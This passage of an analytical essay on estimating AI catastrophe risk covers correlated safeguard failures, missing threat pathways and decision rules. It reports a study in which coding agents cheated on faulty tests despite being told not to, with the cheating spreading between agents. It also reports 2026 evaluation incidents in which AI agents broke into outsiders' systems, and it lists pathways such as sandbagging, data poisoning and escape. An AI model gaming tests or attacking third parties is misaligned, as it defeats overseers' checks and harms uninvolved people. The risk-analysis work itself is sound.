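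### Events with zero probability

This method can also fail by keeping an event's probability at zero, which is harder to notice than an infinite worst case. If the main model gives an event probability zero, then ln(q/p) is infinite for any rival that gives it a positive probability, and so is D. No finite radius r is large enough to include such a rival, so the event has probability zero in every model in the ball.

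This gives developers an incentive to leave barely possible pathways to catastrophe out of their threat models, or not to look for them. At r = 0.01, a developer that gives a pathway a probability of one in a trillion gets a worst case of 0.0005, but deleting the pathway lowers the worst case to zero. To get below 0.0001 while keeping the pathway, the developer would have to give it a probability of about 10^(−48), which nobody could defend.

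Breuer and Csiszár acknowledge the limitation. They ask, for instance, whether someone whose main model is a continuous distribution can be sure that the true distribution isn't discrete. They don't consider this a serious obstacle in practice, because adding distributions with expected losses similar to those of distributions already in the ball hardly changes the worst case. This answer works for small errors in the shape of a distribution but not for a missing pathway, because adding a route to catastrophe can change the expected loss enormously.

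Describing the outcomes more coarsely helps to some extent. Suppose a thief could copy the fictional AI model and run it without safeguards, and the developer never considered this. If the outcomes are the possible combinations of safeguard failures, theft isn't among them. But if the only outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the main model gives catastrophe a probability of 0.0001, and the ball of radius 0.01 includes probabilities up to 0.0038, whatever the cause. A developer should therefore apply the method to the final harm rather than to each pathway separately. This works only because the main model already allowed for a catastrophe by some other route, so it doesn't help a developer whose threat model gives a whole category of harm zero probability.

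Some other measures of distance do allow a positive probability for events that have zero probability in the main model. One is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. With a radius of 0.01, it allows any such event a probability of up to 0.005. But the limit is the same for every such event, whether it is the theft of the AI model or the destruction of the world by a dropped pencil.

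The Wasserstein distance, which Birghila and colleagues also study, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It can treat some events that are impossible under the main model as more remote than others, but only if someone first decides how far apart the outcomes are. For extreme losses, Birghila and colleagues find that the worst case depends on the radius and on that decision, but not on the main model's own tail. To use this distance for AI, someone would have to decide how far a year in which a thief copies an AI model is from a year in which nothing happens, which they could do only after thinking of the theft.

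## Safeguards and attack steps that fail together

The developer in the fictional case calculates its stated risk by multiplying four failure probabilities, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Wrongly assuming independence can distort the estimate far more than misjudging the probabilities. If every safeguard fails twice as often as the developer thinks, the risk is 16 times the stated figure, but if all four always fail together, it is 1,000 times as high. The possible error also grows with each added safeguard. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

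Multiplying probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on the earlier events, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) holds for any two events. SaferAI's method meets this condition by asking experts about each attack step on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. The mistake is to use a failure rate measured in isolation as the second factor. Someone who has already got past a filter is probably more skilled or persistent than the average attacker, so the next safeguard is more likely to fail against them. Even modest dependence between failures would raise the fictional system's yearly risk to the tolerance of 0.001. This happens if the first safeguard fails with probability 0.1 and each later one fails with probability of about 0.22 once the earlier ones have failed.

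### What the separate probabilities allow

Suppose the developer knows how often each safeguard fails but nothing about how the failures are related. If a₁ to aₙ are the separate probabilities, then

max(0, a₁ + ... + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n fail) ≤ min(a₁, ..., aₙ)

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter bounds are possible without information about dependence. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives a short proof. The upper bound holds because the safeguards can't all fail more often than the most reliable one does. The lower bound holds for two safeguards because the chance that at least one fails, a₁ + a₂ − P(both fail), can't exceed 1, so P(both fail) is at least a₁ + a₂ − 1. The argument extends to any number of safeguards.

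For the four fictional safeguards, the lower bound is max(0, 0.4 − 3) = 0 and the upper bound is 0.1. The same failure rates are therefore compatible with anything from no risk to 100 times the tolerance. The bounds also apply to attack steps. In the earlier invented example, three steps succeeded with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the expected harm was $20 million a year. If someone had measured those probabilities separately, the true expected harm could be anywhere from zero to $100 million a year.

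The upper bound depends only on the best safeguard, so adding ten more that each fail 10% of the time would leave it at 0.1. To guarantee that the tolerance is met without assuming anything about how the safeguards' failures are related, the developer would need one safeguard that meets it alone, by failing at most once in 1,000 years.

The true risk could also be lower than the stated figure. Ferson and colleagues give the example of two redundant safety systems, one of which always responds first and wears out while the other stays fresh. A developer that trains its monitoring on the attacks its filter misses hopes for a similar effect. But if the developer believes that its safeguards either fail independently or tend to fail together, the range narrows to between 0.0001 and 0.1, and the stated risk is the lowest possible value. It seems right to treat most AI risk figures obtained by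 multiplying probabilities as lower bounds in this way, since the safeguards protect the same system against the same attackers.

### One flaw behind several failures

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause disables several components. Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration and a shared manufacturing history among the possible causes. They also cite a 1981 work on fault trees, which observed that common causes often outweigh random hardware failures.

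In the earlier formula for a shared flaw, q + (1 − q) × 0.0001, a flaw probability q of 0.01 gives a yearly risk of about 0.01, ten times the tolerance. The risk reaches the tolerance when

q = (0.001 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009

or about once in 1,100 years. Each safeguard fails in roughly one year out of ten, so the shared flaw would have to account for less than 1% of its failures.

A flaw that misses even one safeguard is much less dangerous:

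| The flaw defeats | Yearly risk if it occurs in 1% of years | Flaw probability at which the tolerance is reached |
|---|---|---|
| All four safeguards | 0.0101 | 0.0009 |
| Three | 0.0011 | 0.009 |
| Two | 0.0002 | 0.09 |

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable ones that fail in the usual ways. The fictional case supports this. Suppose a flaw defeats all four safeguards in 1% of years, and the developer can add a fifth. A safeguard that fails 30% of the time but doesn't share the flaw would reduce the risk from 0.0101 to 0.003, while one that shares the flaw but otherwise fails only 1% of the time would reduce it only to 0.01.

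### Wrong-way risk

A bank with a derivative contract loses money if the other party defaults while owing it something. The bank usually has plenty of data on how much the other party might owe and on how likely that party is to default, but little or none on how the two are related. Wrong-way risk is the possibility that default becomes more likely when the debt is larger. For example, one bank might sell put options on the shares of a similar bank. These options gain value when the share price falls, so if the shares collapse, the seller owes a lot of money and is probably in trouble itself.

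Glasserman and Yang (2015), in *Bounding Wrong-Way Risk in CVA Calculation*, keep the bank's market model and its default model as they are and vary only the connection between them:

1. Simulate many possible paths for market prices, and calculate what the other party would owe on each date along each path.
2. Draw up a table with a row for every path and a column for every possible default date, plus one for no default. Each cell holds the joint probability of that path and that date.
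3. Take the row totals from the market model and the column totals from the default model. A linear program, which maximizes a sum subject to constraints of this kind, then finds the cell values with the highest expected loss.

The result is the worst case consistent with both models, just as the upper Fréchet bound is the worst case for the safeguards. Glasserman and Yang consider it too pessimistic because the joint model behind it may be implausible. They therefore penalize relative entropy from a joint model in which market and default are independent. As the penalty gets lighter, the answer moves from the independent model's toward the unpenalized worst case. The computation again starts with exponential tilting, then repeatedly rescales the table's rows and columns until their totals are correct.

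One illustration is a ten-year currency contract between a US bank and a foreign one, analyzed using 1,000 market scenarios. The worst case was more than six times the figure for independent risks. By comparison, Basel III's standardized approach assumed independence and multiplied the result by 1.4. A Gaussian copula, a common way of linking variables through correlations, also fell far short of the worst case, even at its strongest setting.

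For the fictional safeguards, the same method keeps each failure rate at 0.1 and varies the probabilities of the 16 possible combinations of failures:

| Allowed relative entropy from independence | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 0.98 or more | 0.1 |

Without fixed failure rates, the worst cases at 0.01 and 0.1 were 0.0038 and 0.023. Knowing exactly how often each safeguard fails therefore hardly lowers the worst case. But Glasserman and Yang's method allows further constraints, so a developer with any evidence about joint failures can add that evidence to tighten the bound.

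### The default correlations of 2008

The costliest known mistake of this kind involved collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds divided into claims that absorb losses in a fixed order. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) gives an example with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. A senior claim that fails only if both bonds default has a 1% chance of failing when defaults are uncorrelated and a 10% chance when they are perfectly correlated. The fictional case with two safeguards has the same structure.

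Bankers then pooled the middle-ranking claims from many CDOs and divided them up again, which magnified any error. In a simulation by Coval and colleagues, raising the default correlation within each original pool from 0.2 to 0.6 cut the expected payoff of one investment-grade claim from this second pooling by 25%.

The rating agencies had very little data on joint defaults, but their standard software used versions of the Gaussian copula, which needed correlations as inputs. Gary Witt, a former manager at the agency Moody's, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) that the company "made them up" by asking its analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. According to the FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, Moody's later based its estimates on a period of rising house prices and few missed payments. When prices fell nationally, the securities failed at roughly the same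 time. Moody's then adopted a correlation assumption two to three times higher. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) offers anecdotal evidence that the models failed to allow for defaults with a common cause in the wider economy.

An AI developer that estimates joint failures from its first few years of operation could repeat the second of Moody's mistakes, because data from a period without serious attacks may be a poor guide to a period with them. The developer would also have a similar incentive, since assuming independence makes it easier to release its system, just as lower correlations allowed the banks that paid for ratings to sell more top-rated claims.

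### AI systems that fail alike

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of linked failures in AI so far. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, AI systems that use tools and act with little human direction. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

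In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a single problem for five rounds and could see the previous round's code from six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

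The gap between 44% and 2% doesn't prove that agents copied each other, because neighbors worked on the same problem and agents cheat more on some problems than others. No agent cheated on the second problem, for example. Better causal evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid planted a record of teammates' work and changed one feature of it. Adding a single cheat marked as accepted raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Cheating also spread when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

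Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used one kind of coding task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the 44% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often safeguards against catastrophe fail together. But a developer that tested these agents one at a time would have badly misjudged how they behave in a group. If each later safeguard in the fictional case failed 44% of the time once the earlier ones had failed, the yearly risk would be 0.0085 instead of 0.0001.

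Using AI systems from different companies to check one another helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate the problem, since a surprising outcome makes even good forecasters wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the problem more directly by counting how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In one data set, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

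### Evidence that would narrow the range

Tests of single safeguards can't narrow the range from 0 to 0.1, but joint tests can, even if they don't cover all four safeguards at once. Suppose that every test result matches what independence predicts:

| Safeguards tested together | Highest yearly risk that fits the results |
|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.1 |
| Every pair | 0.01 |
| Every group of three | 0.001 |
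| All four | 0.0001 |

All four safeguards can't fail together more often than any three of them do, so error-free results for groups of three would be just enough to meet the tolerance, but real results have sampling error. To show with 95% confidence that all four fail together at most once in 1,000 years, a red team would need about 3,000 simulated years without such a failure. Even if the main model were right, there would be a 26% chance of at least one in that time.

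An easier test is to collect attacks that beat the first safeguard and try them on the second. If the failures are independent, about 10% should get through, and a hundred attacks would usually be enough to distinguish this rate from the break-even rate of 22%. The later safeguards are harder to test this way because few attacks get past all the earlier ones.

The developer can also look for shared components. Ferson and colleagues suggest that parts from a single vendor, or with the same inspection and repair history, may be closer to perfectly dependent than to independent. AI safeguards might similarly share an underlying model, some training data or an administrator account that can switch them all off. Dung and Mai look for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for aligning AI systems by checking each against seven conditions that might make it fail. Training on human ratings, training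 on AI ratings and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system have five conditions in common. Two other techniques, debate between AI systems before a human judge and direct changes to a model's internal representations, share only one. These are exploratory judgments, and two techniques that share a condition won't necessarily fail together when it occurs. The comparison is most useful for deciding which combinations to test first.

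Once the developer has listed the components that could each defeat all four safeguards, it has to keep their combined yearly probability of doing so below about 0.0009. With three such components, each could fail about once in 3,300 years, and no realistic test or record could establish a rate that low. Rebuilding one safeguard so that it doesn't depend on any of them will often be easier, because flaws in those components could then occur ten times as often before the risk reached the tolerance.

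## Pathways that no model in the set contains

Even a perfect joint test of the four fictional safeguards covers only the catastrophes that have to get past them. A thief who copies the AI model and runs it elsewhere doesn't meet any of the four. The full yearly risk is a sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe by a listed pathway) + P(catastrophe by unlisted pathways only)

Methods that range over a model set deal with the first term. Averages and Cont's spread use only the models in the set, and the Fréchet bounds cover only the listed safeguards. A ball around the main model assigns zero probability to anything that has zero probability in the main model. If every model in the set leaves out theft, adding more models of the same kind makes the analysis look more thorough, but theft still contributes nothing to the result.

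Ord and colleagues' correction covers unlisted pathways, because a safety argument that omits one is unsound. But it accounts for them only through the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, for which they had almost no evidence.

### Unknown probabilities and unlisted events

Someone who bets on red from Ellsberg's Urn I knows that the ball will be red or black, and can work out the worst case, an urn with no red balls. But if the urn also held a green ball, and the bettor lost everything they own when it was drawn, no calculation over mixtures of red and black would include that loss.

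*Dark Speculation* makes the same distinction with medicines. A regulator may not know how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and roughly how serious it is. With frontier AI, some possible harms are missing from the developer's list altogether. The developer can make the list formally complete by adding "something else", but has very little evidence about how likely "something else" is.

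An event can also be missing from one organization's list without being unimaginable. That seems to be what happened in 2026.

### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

In July and August 2026, three organizations disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders while taking tests of hacking ability. All three ran the tests without the filters that block hacking in the released products, to measure everything the models could do.

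On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models also reached other systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The test environment belonged to an outside partner, and a misunderstanding had left it connected to the internet.

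The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI found no real-world harm from these incidents, and the worst effect Anthropic found was access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, so none of them was a catastrophe. About 1 run in 12 went wrong at AISI and 1 in 23,500 at Anthropic, but these rates are hard to apply elsewhere because AISI was running a single difficult challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic's figure covers a much broader set of tests.

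### Had anyone listed testing as a route to harm?

Anthropic had published detailed risk assessments earlier in the year, so it's possible to check. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Mythos Preview, names six pathways:

- holding back effort on safety research in general
- undermining particular safety research
- planting weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models
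- poisoning the training data of future models
- escaping from the company and operating independently
- running inside the company without permission

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* had named the same six pathways, plus sabotage at other AI developers and in major governments. Neither document lists a pathway in which an agent attacks outsiders to pass a test. Escape is the closest, but Anthropic found no run in which its models deliberately tried to leave the test environment or copy themselves out of it.

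The April update lists isolation during evaluations among its measures for blocking harmful actions, and it has about a page on "other pathways". But it defines the threat as a model that misuses its access within an organization to tamper with that organization's systems or decisions, which leaves out most attacks on third parties. It also excludes "honest mistakes". Anthropic later reported that its models had mostly taken the real systems for part of a simulation, which is arguably an honest mistake.

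The incidents involved different models from the one in the April update, but the update had already described the relevant behavior. It reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and was very good at hacking, but concluded that this willingness didn't significantly raise the risk of serious harm. According to the AI safety organization Redwood Research, the update also concluded that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Even if that was right, a developer can know a model's propensities and still miss the situation in which they do damage. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

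The other two organizations had more warning. AISI had considered the risk of giving agents internet access, judged it acceptable for earlier models, and by its own account didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but that on-call staff decided the test could continue. According to Fortune (2026), in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the breach, it separately reported that the same unreleased model had left its isolated environments in other tests. Even with the pathway on the list, somebody would have had to raise its probability when the evidence came in.

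### Configuration failures or new behavior

Anthropic at first considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). It had told the models that they had no internet access, which gave them some reason to treat everything they could reach as part of the exercise. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. A later OpenAI test gives this view some support, because the tendency of OpenAI's models to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

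But configuration doesn't explain everything. In the four runs that affected one of the organizations, Anthropic's oldest model recognized that the target was real and carried on. AISI found that a faulty prompt had made the task look impossible in some runs, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. It described the behavior as "possible, sustained, and new". OpenAI's test environment had no open connection to begin with, and the company blames misalignment as well as missing safeguards. By the end of August, Anthropic also blamed two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, though it said it had described both in earlier reports on its models.

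The three disclosures seem unlikely to be a publicity stunt, since one came from a government institute and all of them describe embarrassing mistakes. Some commentators did suspect a stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

A risk estimate should include this pathway whichever side is right, because the harm required both a model willing to attack and an opening to do so. The dispute matters more for predicting future incidents. If the cause was configuration, better-sealed tests should mostly solve the problem, but a model willing to do harm to complete a narrow task could also do so outside testing. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

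### Writing scenarios and pricing them

One partial remedy is to invent possible catastrophes systematically and estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. *Dark Speculation* proposes this approach, which it bases on a US government program for terrorism insurance. In 2024, that program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

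The paper sorts events into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Within each category, the total loss by time t is

J(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and the average loss is ξ, so the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. The estimate adds up the two categories that people can know about:

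estimated yearly loss = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

To produce it, an agency and a group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, repeat six steps:

1. The agency writes one detailed scenario of a catastrophe.
2. The underwriters estimate its probability and the loss it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that really happen.
4. The agency combines all the estimates.
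5. It publishes the scenario and the revised figures.
6. It writes a new scenario, and the process starts again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two incidents a year cost $10 million each, and that the underwriters give an imagined $5 billion disaster a 1% chance per year. Their estimate of the expected annual loss is $20 million + $50 million = $70 million. The paper compares this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and includes only a fraction π of the imagined risk. If π is 0.2, that analyst's estimate is $30 million, which is $40 million lower.

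This comparison shows that speculation adds something, but not that the added amount is right, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate. The paper allows for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes that those errors average out to zero. Without real catastrophes to learn from, underwriters whose estimates were consistently too low or too high would have nothing to correct them. The terrorism program is also only a partial precedent, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise were asked to estimate the losses but not the probability, which is harder to estimate.

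Still, keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is sensible, because a frightening story can make an event seem likely, and underwriters who didn't write it are freer to give it a very low probability. Each scenario can also include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster, which gives a developer something to fix. Under the model, the agency should run another round as long as its expected benefit exceeds its cost, and the advantage over unsystematic analysis is greatest in the early rounds.

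The estimate omits the third category however many rounds the agency completes. The procedure also deliberately excludes gradual harms, although Bales's polycrisis could develop gradually. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios private, because malicious people could learn from them and a misaligned AI system might prefer actions that humans haven't imagined.

### Working back from the loss

An ordinary stress test at a bank starts with a cause, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates the loss. A reverse stress test starts with a loss large enough to ruin the bank and works backward to possible causes. This is useful for finding unlisted pathways because there are far fewer kinds of final harm than ways to reach them.

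In the fictional case, a reviewer could suppose that the catastrophe happened in a year when all four safeguards on the released system worked. This is impossible under the main model, so every plausible explanation is a pathway missing from it. A thief may have copied the AI model, an employee may have used an unprotected version, or the catastrophe may have happened during the developer's own tests.

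Suppose the developer tests the system for one week a year with three of the four safeguards switched off. The remaining safeguard fails with probability 0.1 a year, or about 0.002 a week. If nothing else would prevent a catastrophe, the risk from that one week is twice the tolerance and 20 times the stated risk for the whole year.

The same exercise might have uncovered the 2026 pathway. The reviewer would start by supposing that the developer's model had attacked a company that no user had targeted. For that to happen, the model must have been running without a user, as it does in training and tests, with its filters off, as in tests of hacking ability, and with some route to the internet. Anthropic believed the model had no such route, but a reviewer could have asked how it knew. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify that the model is cut off from the internet before every evaluation.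 Hindsight makes this look easier than it would have been. People doing such an exercise may stop at the first convincing story, and they can't work back from a loss they haven't thought of. The exercise also doesn't estimate how likely each explanation is.

### Counting the types seen once

There is a way to estimate how often new types of incident will turn up. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate is

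P(next incident is of a new type) ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of incidents

Suppose that a developer records 40 incidents in a year:

| Type of incident | Times seen |
|---|---|
| A user gets past a filter | 18 |
| Private data leaks | 11 |
| Someone uses a stolen account | 6 |
| An agent deletes files by mistake | 2 |
| Three other types | 1 each |

The estimate is 3/40, or 7.5%, because three of the 40 incidents would have been new if they had happened last. Each of those three is of a type that appears nowhere among the other 39.

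The result depends on how the developer sorts the incidents. If it treated each of the 11 data leaks as a separate type, the estimate would rise to 35%. The 2026 disclosures are ambiguous in the same way. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) counts at least four in a month. An analyst could treat them as four examples of one type, which would add nothing to the numerator, or as four types seen once each. The method also assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which is doubtful after the release of a more capable model. And it can count only the incidents that somebody notices. Anthropic's earliest ones date from April, but nobody found them until July.

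Even with perfect records, the estimate covers frequent minor incidents and provides almost no information about catastrophes, because it weights incident types by frequency, not by harm. If an unlisted pathway caused a catastrophe with probability 0.005 a year, five times the tolerance, and there were 40 incidents a year, that pathway would account for about 1 incident in 8,000. The developer would almost certainly get the same 7.5% whether or not the pathway existed.

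To turn the estimate into a catastrophe probability, the developer also needs the share of new types that are catastrophic. If 7.5% of 40 incidents a year are of new types, the developer should expect about three such incidents a year. The fictional system has 0.0009 of its tolerance left after the stated risk, so it would pass only if fewer than about 1 in 3,300 of these incidents were catastrophic. None of the seven new types so far was catastrophic, but even if they were a random sample, that would show with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 35%.

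### A number for "other"

A developer can add an "other" entry to its list of pathways and assign it a probability. Choosing that probability is a judgment, though there are ways to make it less arbitrary. Omitting the entry is also a judgment, because it amounts to assigning a probability of zero.

One is to compare it with the developer's record. After every serious incident, someone independent could check whether the latest assessment published beforehand had named the pathway. If a share u of the risk comes from unlisted pathways, then

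total risk = stated risk / (1 − u)

If six out of ten past incidents followed unlisted pathways, and the same were true of catastrophes, the risk in the fictional example would be 0.00025, still within the tolerance. It would reach the tolerance only if nine out of ten catastrophes followed unlisted pathways. But minor incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes. A developer that describes its pathways vaguely enough can also claim to have foreseen almost anything, so the record of past incidents would be of little use unless the assessments were specific.

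The developer should then hold "other" at a fixed amount instead of a percentage of the stated risk. Suppose it sets "other" at 0.0001, equal to the stated risk, and then adds an independent fifth safeguard that cuts the stated risk to 0.00001. The new safeguard does nothing about theft or testing accidents, so "other" should stay at 0.0001, which is now 91% of the total. If the developer had defined "other" as half of the total risk, it would have cut its allowance for unlisted pathways tenfold without learning anything about them.

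A new pathway discovered late in the search is often a sign that there are more to find, so it may not justify lowering the estimate for "other". *Dark Speculation* treats each new scenario as one fewer unimagined event, but it also warns that analysts who speculate may come to underestimate what remains.

Two teams that list pathways separately can roughly estimate how many both have missed, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team lists 20 pathways, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's pathways, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams have listed 25, leaving about five that neither found. This estimate will be too low if the teams think alike or if some pathways are much harder to imagine than others,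 and it doesn't give the probability of the missing pathways. But a developer could commit in advance to lowering the probability it assigns to "other" only when two teams with different backgrounds produce nearly the same list, and to raising it whenever an incident follows a pathway that neither team had thought of.

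## Choosing an action when the models disagree

A developer that has listed its threat models and allowed for the ones it missed still has to decide whether to release the system. When the models favor different actions, nobody can know which action is best without knowing which model is right. Manski (2026) concludes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the most anyone can do is look for a reasonable way to choose.

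Suppose the fictional developer can deploy its system now or delay for a year. Delaying has its own risk, because customers would use systems from less careful developers instead. That risk is 0.0008 a year, whichever threat model is right about the developer's own system. The developer also gives each threat model a weight, which is the probability that the model is right.

| Threat model | Weight | Yearly risk if the developer deploys | Yearly risk if it delays |
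|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| Stronger safeguards | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 0.0008 |
| Shared weakness | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |

Decision theorists agree that one should reject an action if another does at least as well under every model and better under some. This rule doesn't settle the choice here, because deploying is safer under the first two models and delaying is safer under the third. Five other rules can be used to choose between the two actions, but they don't all give the same answer.

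### Averaging over the models

The oldest rule is to multiply each model's risk by its weight and add up the results:

average risk of deploying = 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00057

This is less than 0.0008, so the developer should deploy.

Averaging weights each model by its plausibility, and evidence updates the weights. By Bayes' rule, a model's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it assigned to what happened. For example, if the red team's 600-year joint test of all four safeguards found no joint failures, the weight on a shared weakness would fall from 10% to about 0.6%, and the average risk of deploying would fall to about 0.00011.

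The initial weights are hard to choose. If the developer had given the shared-weakness model a weight of more than about 15% instead of 10%, the average would have favored delaying. Cont found that people have little experience assigning such weights, even in finance, and that statisticians often weight every model equally. Equal weights would put the average risk of deploying at 0.0017, which also favors delaying. But equal weights aren't neutral, because they depend on how one counts the models. Splitting the shared-weakness model into two similar versions would raise its combined weight from a third to a half.

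### The worst case, with and without a penalty

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, set out a rule that needs no weights. It evaluates each action by its lowest expected utility over a set C of probability distributions, then picks the action for which that figure is highest:

choose the action with the highest value of: min over P in C of E_P[utility of the action]

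Under maxmin, the fictional developer picks the action with the lower maximum risk. That action is delaying, which has a maximum risk of 0.0008, compared with 0.005 for deploying.

The motivation for maxmin comes from Ellsberg's urns. Someone who knows nothing about the ratio of colors in Urn I may be unable to settle on one probability for red. If they think the probability could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and judge each bet by its worst case, a $100 bet on either color from Urn I is worth $40 to them. The same bet on Urn II is worth $50. Maxmin therefore explains a preference for Urn II whichever color the bet is on, which no single probability distribution can explain.

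Gilboa and Schmeidler also derived the rule from axioms. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally attractive bets to be at least as good as either. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from Urn I has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Another axiom is that mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome doesn't change which is better. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these and several more standard axioms acts as if they were using maxmin with some set of distributions.

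The axioms don't determine which distributions belong in the set. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) points out that a larger set can mean that someone knows less or that they are more cautious. An outsider who sees the developer delay therefore can't tell whether the developer takes the shared weakness seriously or is just very cautious.

Maxmin also assumes that one of the models in the set is right. Hansen and Sargent's rule drops this assumption. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish the models that someone has a substantive reason to propose from all other distributions, which they include as protection in case every proposed model is wrong. The farther a distribution is from the proposed models, measured by relative entropy, the less it counts. For losses, the rule is

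penalized risk = max over q of [expected loss under q − λ × relative entropy of q from the nearest proposed model]

A lower λ means more fear of misspecification. As λ goes to infinity, the rule approaches maxmin over the proposed models. Maxmin therefore guards against picking the wrong one of the proposed models, but gives no protection if all of them are wrong.

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a single proposed model gives it probability p, the formula simplifies to

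penalized risk = λ × ln(1 + p × (e^(1/λ) − 1))

This always increases with p, so it never reverses the order of two actions that differ only in their probability of catastrophe. The rule ranks deploying above delaying at every λ when only the main model is used, but it ranks delaying higher when all three models are used, as maxmin does.

The penalty makes more difference when the developer compares a risk with a downside that is sure to happen. Suppose a precaution would eliminate the main model's risk of 0.0001, but has a sure downside that the developer considers as bad as a 0.0005 chance of catastrophe. On the stated risk alone, the precaution isn't worth taking.

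| λ | Penalized risk without the precaution | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00017 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.00032 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.0029 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | Yes |

Halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the penalized risk by 40. The developer has no data for choosing λ, just as it had none for choosing the radius of a ball around the main model.

### Rules between the average and the worst case

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights but give bad results extra importance:

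value of an action = sum over models of weight × φ(expected utility under the model)

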